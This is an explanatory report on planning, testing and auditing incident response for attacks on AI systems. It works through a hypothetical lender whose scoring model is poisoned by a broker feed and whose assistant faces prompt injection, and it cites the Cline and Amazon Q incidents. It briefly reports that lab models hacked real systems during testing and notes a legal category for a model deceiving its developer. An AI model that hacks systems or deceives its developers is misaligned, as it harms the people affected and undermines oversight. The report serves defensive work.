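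Scoring a fixed set of reference applications every day would reveal within a day that somebody had replaced the scoring model, but would probably miss a backdoor.

The AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), published in Japan, notes that companies often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and only later discover that AI was involved. At a lender, poisoning could also look like an ordinary rise in loan defaults. The plan therefore needs a criterion that lets staff declare an incident on reasonable suspicion, before anyone has proved an attack.

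### Containment: four ways to limit the damage

For an infected laptop, containment usually means disconnecting it. Ostrey has more choices, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the assistant's power to mark incomes as verified | False entries in loan files | Misleading summaries that underwriters may believe |
| Isolate a data source | Further contamination; for the policy library, the effect on new answers | The effect of poisoned records on a model already trained on them |
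| Switch to an earlier or simpler model | Behaviour that only the current model learned | Weaknesses that both models share |
| Move decisions to underwriters | The scoring model's automatic decisions | Forged documents, and a growing backlog |

The AI Safety Institute recommends containing the smallest affected part so that the rest can keep running. It assesses systems on *observability*, how well staff can see what the system is doing, and *controllability*, how precisely they can limit it. A company that can stop its system but can't see the cause of a problem tends to shut down too much. In one of the institute's invented scenarios, an attacker alters a company's help pages, and the company's call-centre AI starts promising free returns. If the company has good monitoring, it switches to a backup copy of the pages within its existing service; otherwise, it suspends the AI.

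That advice is difficult to follow in the first hours, because the institute also holds that the cause of an AI incident is often hard to find. A lender would usually be safer suspending all automatic decisions first, then restoring parts of the service as the investigation clears them. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long each containment measure should last, which would help keep an emergency suspension from becoming permanent through neglect.

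The switch should be independent of the system under attack. The AI Safety Institute proposes a separate control interface with higher privileges that stays usable when the AI malfunctions. At Ostrey, an administrator should be able to withdraw the assistant's permissions without going through the assistant.

### Recovery: finding a clean version

In ordinary recovery, engineers restore a backup from before the intrusion and check that nobody has altered it. A model backup can pass that check and still be poisoned, so Ostrey needs a version that it trained before the poisoned records arrived. That may mean going back several versions.

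Ostrey retrains its model every 13 weeks. If it discovers poisoned records within 13 weeks of first retraining on them, it can restore the previous model. If discovery takes 50 weeks, Ostrey will have retrained on those records three more times, and the last clean model will be four versions back. A company that keeps only its current and previous models would then have no clean model to restore.

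Deleting the poisoned records does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them, so the engineers have to retrain it. They also have to decide how much to delete. Removing only suspicious records keeps more data but may leave some of the poison in place. Removing everything from the affected source is safer, but Ostrey has to be able to do without that data.

Going back to an earlier model is less useful after an attack with adversarial examples, because the same examples may work on that model too. Ostrey cannot retrain the supplier's model that the assistant uses. It can restore the policy library, change the permissions or move to another model version, but it depends on the supplier for anything else.

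The Coalition for Secure AI recommends testing a model for robustness and bias, and checking it against performance and fairness thresholds, before returning it to service. Ostrey should also retry the successful attack and test new variants of it. A signature can confirm that an archived file is the one Ostrey saved. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced a companion framework on signing.

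### Evidence: keeping what nobody can reproduce

Investigators can often reproduce a conventional incident on a copy of the machine, but this is less reliable with a language model because its answers vary. Ostrey therefore has to record the prompt, the uploaded document, the passages the assistant retrieved, its output, every use of a tool, the filter's verdict and the exact model version as they occur. The AI Safety Institute warns that conventional logs often contain few traces of indirect prompt injection. If Ostrey logs only the final summary, an investigator may never find the instruction that caused it.

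For the scoring model, the evidence is the training data as it was on the day of training, the source and arrival date of each batch, and the code and settings that produced the model.

Storage is cheap, since 500 applications a week at 5 megabytes each come to about 130 gigabytes a year. But the records contain payslips and bank statements, and data protection law restricts how long Ostrey may keep them. If Ostrey deleted records after 30 days, it would lose the records of any attack it discovered after six weeks. Whoever sets the limit should know how long Ostrey usually takes to notice a problem.

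### What the AI guidance adds and omits

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective tasks in AI security, so the experts presumably considered the existing ones inadequate. The existing documents also serve different purposes.

The AI Safety Institute's guidance is the most conceptual. It gives a company two useful questions to ask about each component: whether staff can see what it is doing, and whether they can stop it separately. But it has no step-by-step procedure or reporting deadlines, and it leaves implementation guides for later. It also attributes the four-phase cycle to the third revision of SP 800-61, where Nelson and colleagues present it as the previous model. For the longer term, the institute envisages an "AI as an Incident Judge" that infers the cause and chooses the containment measure.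 Ostrey should be wary of such a system, because it would have to read logs that contain the attacker's text and could itself be open to prompt injection.

The Coalition for Secure AI's playbooks cover detection, severity, containment, recovery and communication, with samples for poisoned training data and prompt injection. The coalition also gives an example matrix of responsibilities, in which an AI engineer takes a model offline and must consult the legal team, but the incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for that step.

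Ostrey would have to adapt that matrix. It has no column for the head of the lending business, although taking the scoring model offline is also a lending decision. It also lists the AI engineer as both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation. If that engineer chose the poisoned feed, someone else should review the findings.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It is mainly about voluntarily sharing information on AI incidents with CISA and other companies, and it does not replace an internal plan. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025). The guide covers generative AI, so it suits Ostrey's assistant better than Ostrey's scoring model.

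### Who must be told, and when

Three sets of rules on AI incidents have reporting deadlines. They differ in who has to report and in what counts as an incident.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Incidents covered | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
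| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of model weights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

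Only the first applies to Ostrey, and probably not in practice until the Act's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. Even then, many attacks would fall outside it. If a fraud ring tricks the scoring model into approving its loans, the loss is mainly Ostrey's own money, which may not count as serious harm to property. The attack would be covered if the poisoning also led the model to decline applicants in breach of discrimination law.

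The Act's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of a serious incident, so the plan should require staff to record that time. Ostrey may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for example by overwriting the only copy of a poisoned model with a retrained one.

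The other two sets of rules concern Ostrey's supplier. They provide for reports to public authorities but not to customers, so the supplier could report an incident to the AI Office without Ostrey knowing about it. Nelson and colleagues recommend putting incident disclosure into supplier contracts. Ostrey also has duties outside AI law. For instance, data protection law sets a shorter deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, which can include unlawful changes to people's records.

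### A poisoned feed at Ostrey, hour by hour

Nine weeks ago, Ostrey began receiving repayment records from a loan broker. A fraud ring had inserted doctored records into the feed. Six weeks ago, Ostrey retrained its scoring model on 240,000 records, 1,400 of them from the broker, and deployed it. The model has since made about 200 automatic approvals and 100 automatic refusals every working day.

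At 09:00 on Tuesday, a credit analyst reviews the 2,000 loans that the new model approved in its first two weeks. Normally about 20 of these borrowers would miss their first payment, but 54 have. Of those, 34 have the same unusual employment and borrowing history, and the model rated all 34 as very safe. The security team finds no intrusion, and the model file matches its hash.

At 10:00, the incident commander declares an incident, because the plan allows this on suspicion that decisions have been manipulated. If the plan had required proof and finding it had taken two days, the model would have approved another 400 loans.

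**10:15.** An engineer copies the model, its settings, the logs and the broker's data before anyone changes them. This takes 15 minutes.

**10:30.** The incident commander suspends automatic approvals and refusals. The head of lending holds payment on loans the model has already approved. The underwriters now have 300 more applications a day and can handle about 100 of them, so the backlog will grow by about 200 a day.

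Thapa and colleagues use the time from detection to containment as a measure of readiness. Ostrey contained the attack 90 minutes after the analyst discovered it, which is quick. But the poisoned model had already been making decisions for six weeks, so an incident record that gave only the 90 minutes would make the company look better prepared than it was.

At 11:30, the data team blocks the feed and cancels the next retraining. This protects future models but not the current one. The team then checks when each batch arrived. The previous model dates from 19 weeks ago, ten weeks before the broker's first delivery, so this feed cannot have affected it.

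At 13:00, the commander has to decide whether to tell the broker. Somebody there may be involved in the fraud, and Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and investigating for longer. After consulting the legal team, the commander waits until the evening, when investigators have finished copying the evidence.

**14:00.** Engineers run the previous model on the 6,000 applications that the poisoned one approved. It would not have approved 330 of them. Two successive models at Ostrey normally disagree on about 4% of approvals, or 240 in this case, so the 330 are not necessarily all fraudulent. The engineers search the 330 for the history that the analyst noticed and find it in 88. Ostrey has not yet paid out 11 of these loans, and the head of lending keeps them on hold. The engineers also check the 3,000 refusals and find no unusual disagreement.

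At 16:00, the head of legal concludes that Ostrey probably has no serious incident to report under the AI Act, but records the time of discovery in case later evidence changes that. The data protection officer separately considers whether the ring altered real people's records.

At 10:00 on Wednesday, the previous model returns to service with a lower limit on automatic loans. It has exactly reproduced 1,000 of its archived decisions, and its accuracy on recent borrowers and its approval rates for different groups are acceptable. Because the model is old, the head of lending allows its use for only two weeks.

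The following Thursday, a retrained model takes over. The engineers have removed all 1,400 of the broker's records, only 0.6% of the training data, instead of trying to pick out the doctored ones. If Ostrey had not saved the previous model, its underwriters would have had to do the model's work for seven working days and built up a backlog of about 1,400 applications.

| Decision | Who must be named in advance | What must be saved in advance |
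|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander and a deputy | The normal rate of missed first payments |
| Suspend automatic decisions | Incident commander and a deputy | Nothing |
| Hold payments | Head of lending | Nothing |
| Choose a clean model | Lead engineer | Source and arrival date of every batch; several earlier models |
| Identify suspect loans | Lead engineer | Every application as the model received it |
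| Return the earlier model to service | Head of lending, on the engineers' test results | The model, its thresholds, the code that prepares its inputs, and archived decisions |
| Remove the feed and retrain | Lead engineer, with a second reviewer | Training data labelled by source |
| Report to authorities | Head of legal | Nothing before the incident, but a copy of the system before anyone changes it |

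Ostrey could suspend automatic decisions and hold payments even if it had archived nothing, as long as somebody with the authority to do so could be reached. Returning to the earlier model would depend on what it had archived. If Ostrey had kept the model but not the code that prepares its inputs, and had since changed how it records income, the model would run without an error but give wrong scores.

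## How an auditor verifies the plan

Ostrey's managers tell the auditor that they have "a tested response plan" for attacks on their AI systems. The auditor should split this into three claims: that a suitable plan exists, that Ostrey has tested it, and that Ostrey has implemented it, meaning that the people, switches and archives it relies on are in place and work. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others, because a company can approve a plan that nobody has rehearsed, or rehearse one whose backups do not exist.

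Suppose the auditor visits in October, and nothing like the poisoned broker feed has yet happened at Ostrey.

### Where the procedures come from

ETSI's baseline standard requires tested plans but doesn't explain how an auditor should check them. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how to meet the UK code on which ETSI based its work, but leaves standards bodies and the assurance industry to decide how to verify each provision. The auditor therefore has to borrow procedures from elsewhere.

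*Auditing Cyber Incident Response and Recovery*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, covers plans, exercises, communication and recovery in detail. It contains nothing specific to attacks on AI, and mentions AI only as a tool for attackers or for detecting incidents. It also cites the 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guide, which Nelson and colleagues have since replaced. Most of its procedures still work for Ostrey, because steps such as checking who approved a plan are the same whatever the plan protects.

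The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) list what an auditor should check for each control in version 1.1 of the alliance's AI Controls Matrix (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The guidelines are written for companies that use AI services built by others, as Ostrey does with its assistant.

Many of the incident response items mention AI but would suit any IT system. The alliance is more specific about models themselves (scanning, signing, monitoring and fallbacks), logging model inputs and outputs, and testing alerts with simulated model faults. Some items in the customer guidelines refer to the application provider instead of the customer, so the auditor should first establish who operates each control.

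The customer guidelines are less useful for the scoring model, which Ostrey trains itself, because they treat the security of training mainly as something to check at a supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance's separate *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are meant for companies that develop, train and distribute "foundational or fine-tuned" models. Ostrey distributes no models, and its scoring model is neither foundational nor fine-tuned, but the auditor can still use parts of these guidelines.

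### Existence: a plan that fits the company

The auditor needs a current plan that somebody with authority has approved and that names an owner for each decision. The plan should cover every AI system in Ostrey's inventory and every attack in its threat model. Most of the work is comparing the plan with documents that other people maintain.

To check approval, the auditor compares the version in the board's minutes with the version staff open when they look for the plan. To check owners, the auditor compares the names in the plan with the staff register. If the plan assigns the rollback to an engineer who has left, the rollback has no owner.

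A date alone does not show that a plan is current. The Cloud Security Alliance expects companies to review their incident policies at least once a year and after significant changes. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" according to risk, which can mean anything from continuous checks to annual ones. The auditor should therefore read Ostrey's change log alongside the plan. If Ostrey approved the plan in February and gave the assistant a new power in April, the plan could be out of date after two months.

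The auditor needs to check the inventory itself, because a system missing from it will also be missing from the plan. Departments often buy software without telling the security team, so the auditor can compare the inventory with suppliers' invoices, cloud bills and the list of data feeds to find AI systems it lacks.

To check which attacks the plan covers, the auditor can draw a grid of Ostrey's two systems against five types of attack. Two of the ten combinations do not apply, because the scoring model does not read instructions and Ostrey did not build it on anyone else's model. The plan needs steps for each of the other eight.

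The IIA suggests comparing a company's plans with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques into 14 categories. This comparison is poorly suited to the scoring model. Poisoned repayment records would probably come under "Impact", which includes manipulating business processes, so a plan could cover all 14 categories without mentioning retraining. Sotiropoulos recommends taxonomies including MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which both cover attacks on AI.

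The grid can also hide empty entries. A plan might have a heading for data poisoning followed by "the team will take appropriate action". The IIA tells auditors to look for descriptions of the important systems and resources instead of generic objectives. The auditor can do this by following one attack all the way through Ostrey's documents:

1. **Risk register:** The entry reads "False records from an outside source teach the scoring model to approve a fraud ring's applications." The head of lending owns this risk.
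2. **Threat model:** The attacker can alter what a data supplier sends but has no access to Ostrey's own systems.
3. **Inventory:** The entry for the scoring model lists its training code, its approval thresholds and every outside feed.
4. **Plan:** Under "Poisoned training data", step 9 reads "Return to the last model trained before the first suspect record arrived. If there is none, rebuild it from the training data of that date."
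5. **Owner:** The lead engineer carries out step 9, and a named deputy stands in.
6. **Resources:** The step gives the locations of the model archive and the training data.

The auditor should also trace a few steps in the plan back to the risks they address. A step that matches no risk often comes from a template that nobody adapted.

Ostrey passes this trace. Every link leads to the next, and step 9 even covers the case where no saved model is clean. But although the documents give a location for the training data, they don't prove that anything is there, that the lead engineer has read step 9, or that the step would work.

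### Testing: three kinds of event

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by NIST as SP 800-84, distinguishes tabletop exercises, functional exercises and tests. The guide predates modern AI, but its definitions are still useful because companies tend to confuse the three.

| | Tabletop exercise | Functional exercise | Test |
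|---|---|---|---|
| What staff do | Discuss their roles in an invented incident | Perform their duties in a simulated environment | Operate a system or component and measure the result |
| Example at Ostrey | Managers talk through a poisoned data feed | Staff receive staged messages, make calls and suspend approvals on a copy of the system | Engineers restore an earlier model and compare its decisions with archived ones |
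| What it can show | Whether people understand and agree on their roles | Whether they can carry out the steps together, and how fast | Whether the tested part works |
| What it leaves open | Whether any equipment works | Whether the steps that the script simulated would work | Whether staff would decide to use that part in time |

A tabletop exercise usually lasts two to eight hours, and a functional exercise lasts from several hours to several days. Tests vary in scope from one component to everything that supports a plan. For Ostrey, a component test might restore a single model file, and a system test might run the whole scoring service using that file. A comprehensive test would take Ostrey from suspending automatic decisions through to resuming them.

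Grance and colleagues reserve the word "test" for systems and components. By their definition, a company that has only discussed its plan has exercised it but has not tested anything. ETSI requires companies to test their plans but doesn't define the word, so Ostrey could call its tabletop exercise a test and probably conform. The auditor should ask what a company means by "tested" and record the answer in the audit report.

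Most of the evidence for this claim is in Ostrey's own records, which should cover five things.

**Scenario.** The invented incident should match an attack in the threat model. An auditor learns little about readiness for poisoning from a ransomware rehearsal. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for scenarios that consider "service disruptions, unexpected AI behavior, or third-party compromise". Ostrey could meet part of this by rehearsing an outage at its supplier, but poisoning, unlike an outage, has no obvious signs. At least one exercise should therefore involve a system that seems healthy. The scenario can be short, since Grance and colleagues warn that participants pick long ones apart instead of discussing the plan.

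The auditor compares the attendance list with the roles in the plan. If the head of lending sent an assistant, nobody rehearsed the decision to hold payments. Grance and colleagues advise that experts who helped design a test should not participate in it, because they already know the scenario. Grance and colleagues also suggest that senior and operational staff hold separate tabletop exercises before a joint one. At Ostrey, a joint session would show whether the incident commander and the engineers agree on who may suspend approvals.

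Times given in a tabletop exercise are estimates, but a functional exercise produces measurements because its organisers send participants scripted messages and record when they sent each one. If a message about unusual missed payments reached the analyst at 10:05 and the incident commander suspended approvals at 10:50, the delay was 45 minutes. The auditor can check both times against the phone and system logs.

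Grance and colleagues recommend deciding how to evaluate an exercise before it starts and writing a report afterwards. A report with no findings is suspect. Sometimes the plan is that good, but more often the scenario was too easy or someone edited the problems out of the report.

Grance and colleagues say only that a coordinator "might" assign follow-up tasks, but the IIA suggests verifying that the company has resolved the problems it found. The auditor should look at the change itself, because a ticket marked "done" doesn't prove that the problem was fixed. If the company found that the deputy could not log in to the control panel, the auditor should ask the deputy to log in.

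Test results also go out of date. Grance and colleagues recommend repeating events periodically and after organisational changes, and note that high staff turnover may call for more frequent tests. Ostrey replaces its scoring model every quarter, so a restoration test from two years ago covered a model, and perhaps tools, that the company no longer uses.

### Why a tabletop cannot show that a model can be restored

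In March, Ostrey held a tabletop exercise about a poisoned broker feed. The facilitator asked how the company would return to a clean model. "We restore the last clean one," the lead engineer answered. "It takes about two hours." Nobody objected, and the report recorded the answer.

That answer is evidence only of what the lead engineer believes. A tabletop, as Grance and colleagues define it, "does not involve deploying equipment or other resources", so nobody at the meeting opened the archive. Ostrey can restore the model only if the file exists, the code that prepares its inputs still runs, the thresholds match, and the engineer has permission to load it. If everyone at the table shares a false belief about the archive, a longer discussion with more people will make them more confident without correcting it.

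The tabletop was still worth holding because it took only a few hours and revealed that two managers each thought they alone could suspend approvals. The IIA similarly says that tabletops can provide evidence of awareness and of a plan's design, but that auditors also need full-scale simulations to show that systems have the right configuration and resources.

Even a functional exercise can fail to reveal a broken rollback. Grance and colleagues describe "simulators", who play the parts of absent people. If a simulator phones to report that the earlier model is running, the exercise continues without staff having to restore it. The auditor should read the script and mark which steps staff performed and which were only assumed.

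A restoration test needs a measurable target, such as "Within four hours, restore a model trained before a given date, and reproduce 1,000 archived decisions exactly." Engineers can run the test on a separate machine, which Grance and colleagues accept when a test might disrupt the business. But a separate machine may have different permissions and a lighter load, so Ostrey should also try the switch on the live service, perhaps during planned maintenance.

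### Implementation: trying the controls

The auditor checks that the plan has been implemented by watching Ostrey's staff use its main controls or by trying them personally. Four demonstrations cover most of what Ostrey would need in the first hours of an attack.

The first demonstration is a rollback. The auditor should choose the date on which the imagined poisoning began, because engineers left to choose will naturally restore last week's backup. The engineers should work only from the written plan. The auditor notes any step that someone supplies from memory, since that person may be unavailable during a real attack. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants evidence that business processes work after a restoration. At Ostrey, that means running test applications through to a decision.

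To test the permission withdrawal, an administrator removes the assistant's power to mark incomes as verified. The auditor then submits a test application and checks the loan file instead of relying on the control panel's message that the change succeeded. Work already in progress can keep its old permissions. If the assistant kept working through its current queue under the old settings for half an hour, it could process about six applications at Ostrey's usual rate of 500 in a 40-hour week.

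The alert demonstration needs a harmless fault. Ostrey scores a fixed set of reference applications every day, so the auditor can arrange for one expected score to be wrong. The analysts shouldn't know about this in advance, but the incident commander should, so that nobody shuts down the lending business because of a drill. The Cloud Security Alliance describes similar tests, in which auditors simulate poor answers from an AI application and follow the resulting alert from person to person. Such a test can show that an alarm reaches somebody who acts on it, but a real attack might not set off the alarm.

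In the last demonstration, the auditor calls the number in the plan at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, asks for the incident commander, and measures how long it takes to reach someone authorised to suspend approvals. Grance and colleagues give a timed chain of phone calls as an example of a test. One answered call is weak evidence that the next will be answered, so Ostrey should make such calls routinely. Even after 12 successful monthly calls, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 22%.

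These demonstrations cover only the days of the audit. For the rest of the year, the auditor needs records.

### Sampling frequent events

Ostrey's plan requires an analyst to review every alert from the injection filter within one working day. The filter raised 1,400 alerts in the past year. Suppose the auditor picks 59 of them at random and finds that an analyst reviewed each one on time.

The auditor calculates the upper bound in the same way as for a run of failed attacks on the assistant. If analysts had missed the deadline for 5% of all alerts, the probability of finding no late reviews among 59 random alerts would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. An auditor who finds none can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the deviation rate is below 5%. A sample of 59 is the smallest that supports this conclusion, because with 58 alerts the probability would be 5.1%.

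One late review in the sample would raise the upper bound to about 7.8%. The auditor would have had to plan a sample of 93 to allow for one late review and still conclude that the rate is below 5%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chose at random from a complete list. A list from the ticketing system would leave out every alert that nobody opened a ticket for, and those alerts matter most, so the auditor should take the list from the filter itself. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to verify that a set of change records is complete before they draw a "representative" sample, but lets them choose the sample size.

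"Below 5%" may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a clean sample of 59 is compatible with nearly 70 late reviews among the 1,400 alerts. A sample of that size is also poor at detecting a short lapse, which might be all an attacker needs. If analysts missed six alerts on one weekend and none during the rest of the year, the sample would contain none of the six about 77% of the time.

Both the alert and the review have timestamps, so software can compare all 1,400 pairs in seconds. The Cloud Security Alliance allows full testing where automated tools make it possible. Sampling makes more sense when a person has to read each item, for example to judge whether an analyst's reason for dismissing an alert was sound.

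### Examining rare incidents one by one

Ostrey has too few incidents for sampling to help. If it had handled three in a year without a mistake, the same formula would give a 95% upper bound of 63% on its rate of mishandled incidents. The incidents would probably also have little in common, so handling a leaked document well would be weak evidence that Ostrey could handle a poisoned model. The auditor therefore has to examine each incident from the first alert to the last corrective action.

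Ostrey has declared one AI incident this year. In May, the supplier updated the assistant's model, which then began to accept illegible payslips as proof of income. The auditor reconstructs what happened from system logs and phone records as well as the incident report, which somebody wrote afterwards:

- **Monday, 09:10:** An underwriter reports two incomes that the assistant should not have verified.
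- **11:00:** The incident commander declares an incident.
- **11:20:** An administrator withdraws the assistant's power to verify incomes.
- **Thursday:** The supplier returns Ostrey to the earlier model version, and the administrator restores the permission after a test.
- **June:** Ostrey closes its only corrective action, which is to have the supplier give ten days' notice of updates.

Containment took 130 minutes from the first report, but nobody knows how many illegible payslips got through before Monday. The IIA suggests checking whether the company identified the weakness and whether its corrective action dealt with it. The auditor opens the supplier's contract and finds that the clause on notice is missing. Ostrey sent the supplier a proposed amendment in June and closed the action, but the supplier never signed it.

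The auditor should also look for undeclared incidents by checking emergency changes, complaints from applicants, sudden runs of corrections by underwriters and unscheduled model replacements. A report of no incidents can mean that nobody attacked Ostrey, that its defences held, or that nobody noticed an attack.

### Suppliers' duties

Step 9 concerns a model that Ostrey trains, but the company needs its supplier's help to roll back the assistant. The auditor therefore checks the plan against the contract, which should oblige the supplier to do everything the plan assigns to it, within a time that suits Ostrey. The main duties are to report incidents, keep earlier model versions available, announce updates, provide logs and answer the phone at night.

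The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a matrix that divides responsibilities between customer and supplier, and contract terms that limit unauthorised changes. It also tells customers to require certificates, audits or third-party assessments instead of taking a supplier's word that it is secure. It asks for a change log that records the reason for each model update and the associated risks, which would have helped Ostrey in May.

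A contract clause can show that the supplier must provide Ostrey with an earlier model version, but it doesn't prove that the supplier still has one. Ostrey can find out by including the supplier in an exercise, as both the IIA and the Cloud Security Alliance suggest. A large supplier may decline to take part for a small lender, in which case Ostrey can at least call the emergency number and ask for the previous version in a test account.

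### Ostrey's audit file

On the day of the rollback, the auditor tells the engineers to assume that the first poisoned records arrived 30 weeks ago. Ostrey trained the two archived models 5 and 18 weeks ago, so both would have learned from the poisoned records. The model from 31 weeks ago would be clean, but Ostrey deleted it when the current one went into service.

The engineers turn to the second sentence of step 9 and look for the training data from that date, but none exists. Ostrey's training code reads directly from the loan database, which overwrites a borrower's record whenever new information arrives, and nobody saved a copy.

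The lead engineer suggests retraining on today's records without those from the suspect source. This would be a sensible fallback if Ostrey could identify those records, but the database stores only the latest source for each one. If a broker falsified a record in March and another lender updated part of it in May, the database would list that lender as the source, even though some of the broker's false entries remained. The auditor ends the demonstration after 40 minutes.

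The auditor then asks for the previous model, to see how far the problem extends. The engineers restore it in 50 minutes, and it reproduces all 1,000 archived decisions.

| Claim | What the auditor did | What the auditor found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: approval | Compared the board's minutes with the version staff use | The board approved that version in February; Ostrey reviewed it after the May incident | Met |
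| Existence: owners | Compared nine names with the staff register | All nine still work in the stated roles | Met |
| Existence: coverage | Checked the inventory against invoices and the plan against eight combinations of system and attack | No missing system; steps for all eight | Met |
| Testing: tabletop | Read the March scenario, attendance list and report; checked each correction | Poisoned feed; all nine owners attended; four findings, all corrected | Met |
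| Testing: functional exercise and restoration test | Asked for records | Ostrey has held neither | Not met |
| Implementation: rollback | Watched engineers follow step 9 for poisoning that began 30 weeks ago | No clean model and no saved training data | Not met |
| Implementation: permission withdrawal | Submitted test applications after the change | New applications blocked; the existing queue ran for 30 minutes | Partly met |
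| Implementation: alert | Arranged one wrong reference score | An analyst opened a ticket after 25 minutes; the plan allows 60 | Met |
| Implementation: night call | Called at 02:00 on a Sunday | The deputy answered after 11 minutes; the plan allows 30 | Met |
| Implementation: filter alerts | Compared timestamps for all 1,400 | Six late reviews, all from one weekend in August | Partly met |
| Implementation: past incident | Traced the May incident to closure | Ostrey closed the corrective action without a signed amendment | Partly met |
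| Implementation: supplier's duties | Read the contract beside the plan | Duties to report incidents and keep earlier versions; no duty to announce updates | Partly met |

The rows on existence and the tabletop describe a well-prepared company, and an auditor who had stopped there would have had nothing serious to report. The failed rollback leads to this finding:

> **Ostrey cannot restore a clean scoring model if it discovers poisoned training data late.** Step 9 of the response plan requires engineers to return to a model trained before the first suspect record arrived, or to rebuild one from the training data of that date. ETSI's baseline standard recommends that operators ensure they can restore a known good state, and Ostrey agreed before the audit to treat this as a requirement. In October, engineers could not carry out step 9 for poisoning that began 30 weeks earlier. They could restore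 the previous model, but Ostrey keeps no older ones and has never saved its training data. It can therefore recover from poisoning discovered within 13 weeks of first training on the affected records, but not reliably after that. The plan names an owner for the model archive but none for the training data. Participants in the March tabletop assumed that both existed, and Ostrey had never tested a restoration before October. After a late discovery, Ostrey would have to suspend automatic decisions. The lead engineer estimates that collecting the original records again would take four weeks, and at 200 unprocessed applications a day the backlog would reach about 4,000. Ostrey should save the training data (about half a gigabyte), code, settings and finished model at every retraining, and name an owner for these copies. The head of legal and the lead engineer should agree how long to keep them,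 based on data protection law and how late Ostrey might discover an attack. Ostrey cannot recreate the data it has already overwritten, so the gap will remain for past training runs. It should repeat the rollback after the next two retrainings, when the oldest saved copy will no longer be the current model, on a date the auditor chooses.

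## Whether an audited plan means better protection

Suppose Ostrey corrects everything in the auditor's file. It saves its training data at every retraining, rehearses the rollback and gets its supplier to sign the missing clause. Next year's audit result will be better, but that does not prove that the next attack will cost Ostrey less. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Some attacks will succeed, whatever defences a company chooses.
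2. A faster response reduces the harm.
3. Companies that have tested their plans respond faster.
4. Auditors can tell a tested plan from one that exists only on paper.

Strong evidence supports the first premise. The second is true of some harms but not others, the third has little direct evidence, and the fourth depends on what the auditor does.

### Attacks that succeed anyway

Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and David C doubts that developers can ever eliminate prompt injection. Companies with far more security staff than Ostrey have also had failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

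This is a reason to prepare for a successful attack, but not to neglect defences. If a CaMeL-style design prevents Ostrey's assistant from sending files outside the company, Ostrey gains more from checking that design than from rehearsing its response to a leak.

### What speed saves

The harm H from one attack can be divided into two parts:

H = h + r(t₁ + t₂)

Here h is the immediate harm, r is the harm added each day, t₁ is the time to detect the attack, and t₂ is the time from detection to containment. A response plan mostly shortens t₂, and it shortens t₁ only if it also improves how staff look for attacks.

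In the invented case of the poisoned broker feed, Ostrey approved 88 suspect loans in 30 working days, or about three a day. If containment had taken two days instead of 90 minutes, Ostrey would have approved about six more. If the analyst had noticed a week earlier, it would have approved about 15 fewer. Earlier detection would therefore have prevented more suspect loans than a faster response.

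The attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, shows the value of a fast response. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, reports that an unauthorised party released an altered version at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, and that Cline released a corrected one at 11:23 a.m. Rescana, a security vendor, reports about 4,000 downloads in between, or roughly 500 an hour. An outside monitoring company had flagged the altered version after 14 minutes. If downloads came at a steady rate, withdrawing it within an hour would have prevented about 3,500 of them. The altered version only installed a legitimate program that users had not asked for, but destructive code would have reached the same machines.

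A slow response sometimes does no harm. In July 2025, an attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS (2025) confirmed that the code had gone out to users but said a syntax error had stopped it from running. Particle News' *Amazon bolsters Q extension security after malicious prompt injection* dates the insertion to 13 July and AWS's public acknowledgement to 23 July, though AWS's own notice confirms only the second date. The attacker's mistake made both h and r close to zero, so the lack of damage is not evidence that AWS had a good plan.

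AWS's response still had weaknesses that an auditor could learn from. The first notice, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), credits outside researchers with reporting the problem and describes the change as "attempted", although the later bulletin confirms that the code reached users. An exercise in which staff had to draft a notice from incomplete facts might have prevented that error, but checking that the plan named somebody to write public notices would not have.

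### Drills and insurance claims

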